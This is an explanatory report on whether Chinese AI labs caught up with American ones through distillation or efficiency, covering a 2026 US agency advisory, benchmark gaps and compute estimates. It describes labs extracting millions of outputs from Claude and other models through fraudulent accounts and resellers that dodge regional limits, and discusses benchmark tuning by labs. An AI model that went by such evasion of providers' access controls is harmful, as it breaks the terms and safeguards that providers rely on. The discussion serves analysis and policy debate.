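# Efficiency or copying: how Chinese AI labs narrowed the gap with American ones

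## What did the US agencies allege, and what was the efficiency reply?

Since early 2025, a handful of Chinese companies have released large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, that come close to the best American ones on many tests. They did so despite US restrictions on China's access to the most powerful AI chips. In September 2026, three US agencies alleged that six of these companies had built their models mainly by training them on the outputs of American models. Five days later, Fortune magazine published another explanation by two industry analysts, who thought Chinese labs had learned to do more with less computing power.

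Both explanations depend on what it takes to make such a model and on what *distillation* and *efficiency* mean. People in the dispute use these two words for several different things.

### How a language model is trained

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It processes text as a string of tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, thousands of times if the answer is long. The computing power needed for this arithmetic is called compute. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or money. Companies that sell access to a model usually bill by the token.

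Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but only continues whatever text it is given. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) repeats the prediction exercise on a much smaller set of example answers to teach the model how to respond to a question or work through a problem. Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need example answers. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, a test or a grader scores its attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of what a model writes during RL is a reasoning trace, the working that comes before its final answer.

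Labs repeat and mix these stages. The Chinese company Z.AI released its model GLM-5 in February 2026. According to Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, Z.AI started with a base model, applied SFT and then ran three rounds of RL: one for reasoning, one for agentic work (tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps) and one for general behaviour.

### Two meanings of distillation

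The technical meaning of distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The most accurate systems were too big and slow to serve to large numbers of users, so the three Google researchers trained a big model first and then used it as the teacher of a small one. Given a picture of a BMW, a teacher that classifies photographs puts nearly all its probability on the correct answer, but it also gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, many times larger than the one it gives "carrot". Those ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises, so the student trains on the teacher's whole set of probabilities, called "soft targets", instead of only the correct label used in ordinary training.

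Very small probabilities have almost no influence on training, and Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by flattening the distribution. The network computes a score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher value brings the probabilities closer together, so the difference between the truck and the carrot starts to affect training. The teacher and student both use the higher temperature during training, and the student's is set back to 1 afterwards.

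They tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected a single setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned to recognise them from the probability of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

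An outside lab cannot do this with Claude or GPT. It reaches those models through an API, which lets software send a request and receive text but does not expose the information the technique requires, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* People now use "distillation" for a cruder method, in which a lab collects a stronger model's written answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" would be a better name.

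Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one of the documents accusing Chinese labs, describes distillation as a legitimate method that frontier labs, the makers of the most capable models, routinely use to create smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude in breach of its terms of service.

Copied answers mostly enter a model at the SFT stage. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says they are used there and in midtraining, a phase between pretraining and SFT, and that a lab must still do a lot of data filtering and RL afterwards. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, agrees that copied data gives a model a starting point and that the big improvements come from RL. It says copying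 is attractive because a model's answers cost far less than those of human experts and are nearly as good. These are practitioners' judgements, not measurements, but they bear on the US agencies' later claims.

### What the agencies alleged

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, over millions of exchanges, each consisting of a request and its reply. They say the Chinese government was likely aware of this. They also allege that part of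 the traffic ran through "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that helps buyers get around the American companies' regional restrictions.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique. But in their advisory they go beyond complaining about broken terms of use, and claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six firms' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is the weakest step in the general argument, because a lab can go to great trouble to collect data that improves the finished model only modestly. The agencies could be right about the volume of traffic and still be wrong that distillation is central to the firms' strategy.

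American companies and officials had made similar accusations all year. On 12 February OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns. Defense One (2026) noted that the memo did not name any company.

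### Beijing's replies

Two Chinese ministries responded to the advisory on 9 September. At the foreign ministry's regular briefing, a reporter asked about the claim that distillation was at the core of the companies' strategies. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China's AI development came from "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" and told Washington to stop making false allegations, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026). She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

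The commerce ministry went into more detail. Its spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that model companies use worldwide, including in the US. The spokesperson said some US firms had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. Neither ministry discussed any of the six companies individually.

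In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The commerce ministry flatly rejected the charge but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Moonshot's own reply that month was closer to an efficiency argument. It told a Chinese newspaper that the model's gains came from original improvements to its underlying architecture, the German broadcaster DW (2026) reported. Moonshot declined to comment on the September advisory, according to AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026).

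### What the Fortune article reported

The fullest popular statement of the efficiency case is Mia Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, which Fortune published on 13 September 2026. She starts from a Stanford report that put Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's earlier in the year, and a White House estimate that the United States has 74% of the world's compute. She calls the agencies' allegations "one potential explanation" for the near-parity, then writes that analysts see a different advantage, the ability to get more value from limited resources.

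One of the analysts, Brendan Burke, covers semiconductors and supply chains at the research firm Futurum Group. He focused on attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to all the others and determines which connections matter. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. Burke said Chinese labs found algorithms that cut the complexity of these calculations "by an order of magnitude" and also improved results, because their models could summarise the most relevant tokens. In his view, the labs found these algorithms because they had less compute and needed a more efficient method, while American labs at first used more compute with an inefficient one.

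The other is Ameya Kanitkar, cofounder of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI. Kanitkar said that in the corporate workflows Larridin tracks, Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi (versions 2.6 and 2.7) handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" and cost a fifth as much as American ones. Kanitkar added that American models are still better at the most complex tasks.

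Neither analyst measured how much of the catching up is due to efficiency. Burke suggested how and why the labs became more efficient, but his order-of-magnitude saving applies only to attention, one part of the computation. If attention took up half the arithmetic in a training run, cutting it tenfold would still leave the whole run with 55% of its original arithmetic. Kanitkar's figure describes finished models in use at companies, and would be the same whether Moonshot had invented everything in Kimi or copied all of it. Fortune's headline, in which the labs close the gap "by just being more efficient", goes well beyond what either analyst told the magazine.

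Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also presents the efficiency view, describing Chinese labs as intensely focused on getting performance out of limited compute and memory. A commentary on the law and policy site Just Security, by contrast, draws on the February disclosures to argue that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial, but in Interconnects he also calls the idea that Chinese labs are substantially more efficient misleading. He would grant them a slight edge, which he attributes to necessity, and he suspects that their approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to the Americans than they are.

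### Four meanings of efficiency

Some of this disagreement arises because "efficiency" can refer to at least four different claims. A lab may need less compute to train a model of a given ability. Its model may need less compute for each token it reads or writes. The model may use fewer tokens to complete a task. Or the company may charge less per token.

Kanitkar's "fifth of the cost" could reflect any of the last three. A customer's cost for a task is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. A Chinese model could therefore cost a fifth as much as an American rival by using the same number of tokens at a fifth of the price, or twice as many at a tenth of the price. The price per token depends on what the model costs to run and on the seller's margin, which a company can cut to gain market share without any engineering.

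Only cheaper training directly explains how a lab with less compute arrives at a given capability. The usual way to put this is in terms of effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{gains from better algorithms and data}$$

A lab with a tenth of its rival's physical compute has to be ten times as efficient to match it, and that advantage has to come from something the rival lacks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI computing, makes this the test of every efficiency claim, because a trick that benefits both sides equally leaves the tenfold gap in place. The same test applies to Burke's attention algorithms. American labs read the research literature, and a method is especially easy to borrow when the model that uses it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and study it.

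Running a model more efficiently helps with training indirectly. During reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at problems, and Lambert writes in Interconnects that this takes up most of the compute. A lab whose model needs less compute to run, or solves problems in fewer tokens, can run more attempts on the same chips, which it couldn't do just by lowering its prices.

Distillation also saves compute. Epoch AI lists it as one of three ways a lab with little compute can keep up, along with inventing better methods and replicating the leaders' methods. Epoch finds distillation the most convincing of the three, with savings of perhaps several-fold, though the evidence is thin and Epoch doubts that the savings reach a factor of ten. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone". The compute-heavy work of producing good answers has already been done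 on American chips, so the lab that distills uses its own compute only to train on those answers.

The NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek distilled American models to reduce its compute and research costs, and China's commerce ministry defends distillation as a way to make models learn more efficiently. A lab with modest hardware could therefore produce a strong model through either copying or efficiency, so the model's strength alone can't show which explanation is right. Both can also be true of the same model, since a lab can redesign its attention mechanism, train the new model on Claude's answers and then run months of RL on its own chips.

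## How close are Chinese models to American ones?

In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best released American ones on broad collections of tests. They were closer on everyday coding and in people's votes between chatbot answers, and further behind on some of the hardest tests. The small percentages in the news, including Fortune's 2.7%, leave out most of this.

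### What a 2.7% lead means

Fortune's figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Stanford took it from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the top rating, 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, had 1,464. Fortune's September article named DeepSeek instead, but DeepSeek's rating was 1,424. That put it 79 points behind Anthropic, about twice ByteDance's gap of 39.

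In a chess-style system, a model that leads by $D$ points should win this share of comparisons:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

ByteDance trails Claude by 39 points, which means that voters would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. DeepSeek trails by 79 points, which raises that figure to about 61%. These advantages are modest, perhaps partly because people often ask questions that both models can answer well.

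The percentage means very little, because only the differences between ratings affect the predictions. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the expected results would stay the same, but Anthropic's lead would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%.

The lead is more informative when compared with the speed of progress. The top American rating rose 98 points in 13 months, from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026. At that pace, a 39-point lead is about five months of progress.

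Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, did even better. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 entered Arena's text ranking above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 replaced it in June. K3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which involves building web pages and interfaces.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, also measures the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) puts the gap at 10% to 15% on average over the previous 12 months, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, when Z.AI released GLM-5.2. The gap fell to around 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

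Neither outlet published the formula, although ChinaTechNews refers to LiveBench, a public ranking of models by their test scores. If Bloomberg Intelligence is comparing average scores, some of the fall could come from how the tests work. A leader that solves 97% of the problems can barely raise its score, while a follower at 85% can still gain 12 points on it. The percentage gap would then shrink even if the follower stayed as many months behind as before.

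### The lag in months

To express the gap as time, researchers need a single scale for models that differ widely in ability and may have taken different tests. They usually build it with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so a correct answer to a hard question counts for more than one to an easy question.

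The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses a simple version of this. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then found the values that best fit the results and converted the abilities to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI put the lag at about eight months because V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, an American model from that much earlier.

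GLM-5.2 did somewhat better. It came out on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December, so the lag was about six months. CAISI is part of the US government, which accuses these companies of copying, but its method has some protection against bias. CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a public science test.

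Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests in a similar way, but also estimates how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months, and no Chinese model has ever led.

Epoch had not published an ECI score for Kimi K3 when the model came out, so a pseudonymous analyst estimated one from the test results available at the time. The estimate in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) was 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval from about 154 to 158. That placed K3 between two American models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old. Fable 5 scored 160.

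K3 looked much closer on another index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ranked it third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Using the same method of comparing release dates, scaling01 found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on this index.

The two indexes weight abilities differently. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and the company sets the weights by hand. scaling01 considers it a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability. ECI gives more credit for hard problems, and K3 was weak on some of those. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. K3 may therefore be nearly level with the American models as a coding assistant but further behind them in mathematics.

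Even a lag measured in months can understate the gap. Epoch AI's newer comparison covers open-weight models, and many of the best of these are Chinese. It found that since January 2026 they have trailed closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. But Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points should take about seven months. The two figures can differ because progress comes in jumps. When an American lab releases a much better model, the gap in points grows that day, but the lag in months doesn't jump, because it is counted from the date American models passed the Chinese level.

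scaling01 therefore also estimated how long Chinese labs would need to reach the existing frontier. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, with an ECI score of about 161, in April 2026. If Chinese models continued on their trend, they would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months later.

These comparisons also leave out models that the labs have finished but not released. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. scaling01 suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their strongest models in July because the law on releasing systems with dangerous cyber and weapons-related abilities was unclear. He also thinks that more thorough safety testing by American labs could add a month to the real gap. Chinese labs also delay releasing finished models, so the real gap is larger than the measured one only by the difference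 between the two delays.

### Do Chinese labs tune their models to the tests?

Benchmark tuning means training or selecting a model to score well on known tests without improving as much on other tasks. Lambert suspects that Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes their models look better than they are. He wrote in Interconnects that he thinks they do this because they need momentum and brand recognition in a crowded market.

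The labs' own reports show smaller gaps than outside tests. On the tests that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The eight-month lag came from the tests that CAISI selected. Moonshot reported results from 35 tests. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 measured vision or agentic work, and scaling01 found no cybersecurity or serious mathematics tests in the full set. A lab can make a model look better without tuning it, by reporting the tests on which it does well.

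Private questions are a better check, because a lab cannot train on tests it has never seen. CAISI wrote one such test, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. Hidden test cases check whether the new version works. CAISI also used a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen. The table shows some of CAISI's results, as percentages, for three American and two Chinese models.

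| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 39 |
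| PortBench (rewriting programs) | private | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 79 | 63 | – | 46 | – |

Compared with Opus 4.6, the two Chinese models did better at school mathematics, about the same on science and slightly worse at fixing software. On PortBench they were 16 and 18 points behind. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. Both are newer than Opus 4.6, which clearly beat GLM-5.2 on PortBench.

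Tuning would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in how hard the tests are. The private tests are harder than the mathematics and science tests, where nearly every model scores around 90% or more, leaving little room for a gap. Although the hacking puzzles are public, DeepSeek was still 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on them and 39 behind GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.4 mini, the small American model in the table, helps to distinguish between the two explanations. It scored about the same as the Chinese models on the public software test. If DeepSeek and Z.AI had tuned their models to that test much more heavily than OpenAI had, their models should have scored lower than GPT-5.4 mini on the private one, but they scored slightly higher. This isn't conclusive, since OpenAI may have tuned its small model too. Epoch AI thinks models trained on another model's outputs are more prone to this problem,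 and cites OpenAI's mini models, which often do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

A model's score can also drop sharply on a new test for reasons unrelated to tuning. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 88.2 on version 2.1 of Terminal Bench, a coding test, and 28.3 on version 3.0, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The drop would be evidence of tuning only if American models with similar scores on the old version fell much less on the new one.

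Lambert is undecided. In an interview with Grace Shao, *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*, he put Chinese labs six to nine months behind on benchmarks and said he had always found closed models better in ways that are hard to measure. But he also said that open models get very impressive scores even on obscure tests that Chinese labs surely don't train on. He admitted he might be biased, since he uses open models less. At the time, he thought no open model worked well in a coding agent such as Claude Code, and for him the practical question was whether one would by the end of 2026.

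American labs have faced the same suspicion. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to climb the rankings and of possibly training on test questions, which Meta disputed. Stanford HAI also cites Singh and colleagues, who argued that companies could privately test several variants on Arena and showed that training on Arena-style data raises a model's score on Arena-style tests. If labs in both countries tune their models to the tests, only the difference in how much they tune distorts the measured gap. CAISI's results are consistent with somewhat more tuning in China, but they don't show how much more, and the difficulty of the tests explains at least part of what looks like tuning.

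### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap has narrowed most in people's votes, and most of that narrowing happened by early 2025. In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 Arena points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, Fortune (2026) reported in April. With a lead of that size, GPT-4 would have won at least 85% of comparisons. By February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind the leading American model. The gap was wider in March 2026, at 39 points, than in February 2025, although Stanford says it has "effectively closed".

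Measured in time, the gap changed much less over those years. The average lag of seven months on ECI covers models released from 2023 to the end of 2025. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the capability gap had stayed roughly the same, and tentatively attributed this to a similarly stable compute gap. It also quoted Tang Jie of Zhipu (now Z.AI) as saying that the gap might be "actually widening". Tang had less reason than most to understate the abilities of Chinese models, but he said this before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were released. In October, China Daily reported a milder assessment from him, that China still needed to catch up in high-end chips and basic AI architecture and to produce more original breakthroughs.

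Several measures moved in China's favour during 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage fell steeply between May and September. CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and about six for GLM-5.2 in June, and the estimated ECI lag for Kimi K3 in July was around five months. These lags are for single models from different companies, so the decline could partly reflect which lab happened to release a good model.

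Britain's AI Security Institute has a more consistent comparison, though only for cybersecurity. It found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the best closed models, and that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind. After the institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, and that the results fit the earlier estimate of four to seven months.

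The choice of index also affects the forecast. When scaling01 extended the trend lines for the two countries' best models, the Chinese line overtook the American one in 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never did on ECI. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's AI industry institute, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has been two to three months behind since. Epoch's series contradicts the first figure, because the longest lag it shows since 2023 is 14 months.

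Measured in months, the gap seems to have narrowed by perhaps two or three since 2025, after about three years in which Chinese labs mostly stayed the same distance behind. Keeping pace was an achievement, because American models were improving quickly and Chinese labs had far less compute. The main thing to explain, whether by copying or efficiency, is how they did this, and the recent narrowing is a smaller part.

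## How much less computing power do Chinese labs have?

At the start of 2026, China had roughly an eighth of America's AI compute. The gap was wider for the small independent labs and narrower for ByteDance and Alibaba. The shortage is real, but its size is uncertain because estimates depend on how many restricted chips reached China and how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The national gap

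Fortune's figure of 74% for the US share of the world's compute comes from the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which the White House published in January. The gap with China can't be calculated from that figure alone, because the other 26% covers every other country. If China had all of it, the American lead would be less than three to one. If China has an eighth as much compute as the US, its share is about 9%.

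The estimate of an eighth comes from Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View, who spent a week visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics labs. Huxiu published their essay in Chinese as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026) ("Chinese AI may be replaying Toyota's defeat of Detroit"). They estimate that American labs had three times as much usable compute as Chinese labs in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. By the end of 2025, Chinese labs had about as much compute as American labs had two years earlier.

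Other recent figures are similar. Dan Wang gives a ratio of about seven in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026) gives about nine in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

Cottier and Bye (2026), of Epoch AI, compared single sites in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They used satellite images to count the cooling units at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, then estimated how much heat the units could remove and so how much power the computers inside could use. They used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the racks. They estimated that the campus could hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a common unit.

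Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye's 90% interval for Horinger is wide, running from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Cottier and Bye's sales figures give a better idea of the national gap than the 7% does, since a country can spread its chips over many smaller sites. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each with about 0.76 times the performance of an H100. Together they would equal about 690,000 H100s, or around 60% of Colossus 2.

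### The gap between companies

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI spent even more than Anthropic.

The big technology companies are in a different position. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. That is about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent four to five times as much on AI infrastructure in 2025, about $80 billion.

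Azhar and Petrovic describe ByteDance as the great exception among Chinese labs, with money, compute and distribution that none of the others can match. People at the other labs spoke of it with envy and worry. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. A ratio that low is unlikely to apply to a start-up like MiniMax, but it could apply to a company the size of ByteDance or Alibaba.

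The idea that Chinese labs have extremely little computing power is therefore much truer of some than of others. Alibaba is the only technology giant among the six companies in the joint advisory. ByteDance, which had the highest-rated Chinese model on Arena in March 2026, isn't one of the six. Efficiency and copying are less necessary to explain ByteDance's success than Moonshot's or Z.AI's.

Export controls are only one reason Chinese start-ups are short of computing power. They also have less money. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, while American ones raised $285 billion, about 23 times as much. American start-ups would therefore have far outspent Chinese ones even if Nvidia had been free to sell to both. Azhar and Petrovic still consider the controls the more important constraint, while Chan blames both the controls and a lack of capital.

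### Training runs and research

Epoch AI's clearest comparison of individual models is between two early reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, ten times as many. For the o1 figure, Epoch assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added relatively little compute. Both models are much older than the ones now in dispute.

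The gap in training compute between the United States and China has grown, though not dramatically, according to Epoch AI. But the models with the largest training runs aren't always the best. Epoch suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, and ByteDance's Doubao Pro were all inefficient for their size. Comparing the largest runs can therefore give a misleading idea of how much compute a leading model needs.

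A lab's total research compute matters more than the compute used for its final training run, because most of the total goes to experiments. Researchers try a new design on a small model, then repeat the test on larger ones, since a change that helps a small model may not help a big one. The final run uses only the methods that worked. The reported cost of that run, such as the well-known $5.6 million for DeepSeek's V3, excludes the cost of finding those methods. MiniMax and Z.AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, although they can read about other labs' discoveries.

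Two labs could therefore spend the same amount on their final runs while one had ten times as much compute for research. The richer lab could test many more ideas, but it wouldn't make progress ten times as fast. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and people have to decide what to try next. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root:

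$$\text{research speed-up} \approx \sqrt{\text{compute ratio}}$$

By the same rule, a lab with ten times the compute would work about three times as fast. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that having less compute slows research by less than the compute ratio implies.

Labs also need compute to serve their users. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese models processed about 9,000 trillion tokens in February 2026, more than twice the 4,000 trillion that the main American and European providers processed. They calculate that if half of China's compute went to serving users, the rest would roughly equal what American labs had for training in mid-2023.

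Their estimate of about 300 trillion tokens a day may be too high. The Chinese translators note that China's National Data Administration reported 140 trillion for March. American companies also serve customers, and Microsoft and Anthropic have said that a lack of compute cost them revenue. Serving users widens the research gap only if it takes a larger share of compute in China than in the US. If it takes half in both countries, the American advantage in research compute is still eight to one.

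### Huawei's chips

The US began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has since expanded the controls intermittently, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Huawei is the main domestic alternative to Nvidia, but it makes fewer chips and each one is less powerful. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the two differences and finds that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

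Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei will produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 and the United States 6.89 million. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip, about 2.5 times as powerful as an H100. Azhar and Petrovic write that Huawei plans to ship 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, each roughly equal to an H100. That would be about 300,000 B300-equivalents, nearly twice the think tank's highest figure but still less than a twentieth of the American total.

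The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026. That gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia's chips are also improving, and their advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period.

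Chinese demand for Huawei's AI chips already exceeds what the company can make, so in September 2026 it shelved its plans to sell them abroad, according to Shilov (2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

Chinese chips are also harder to use than their performance figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Domestic chips may still be good enough for large training runs. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

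### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese labs have more compute than Huawei's output and legal imports would suggest. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), who work at the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

Horinger's computers use about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), so 1.5 gigawatts is nearly nine times as much. At Horinger's efficiency, that power would run the equivalent of more than 700,000 H100s. The true number is probably higher, because Nvidia's chips do more work per watt than Huawei's. The restricted chips may provide at least as much compute as all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March. An estimate of the national gap that leaves out most of the restricted chips considerably understates China's compute.

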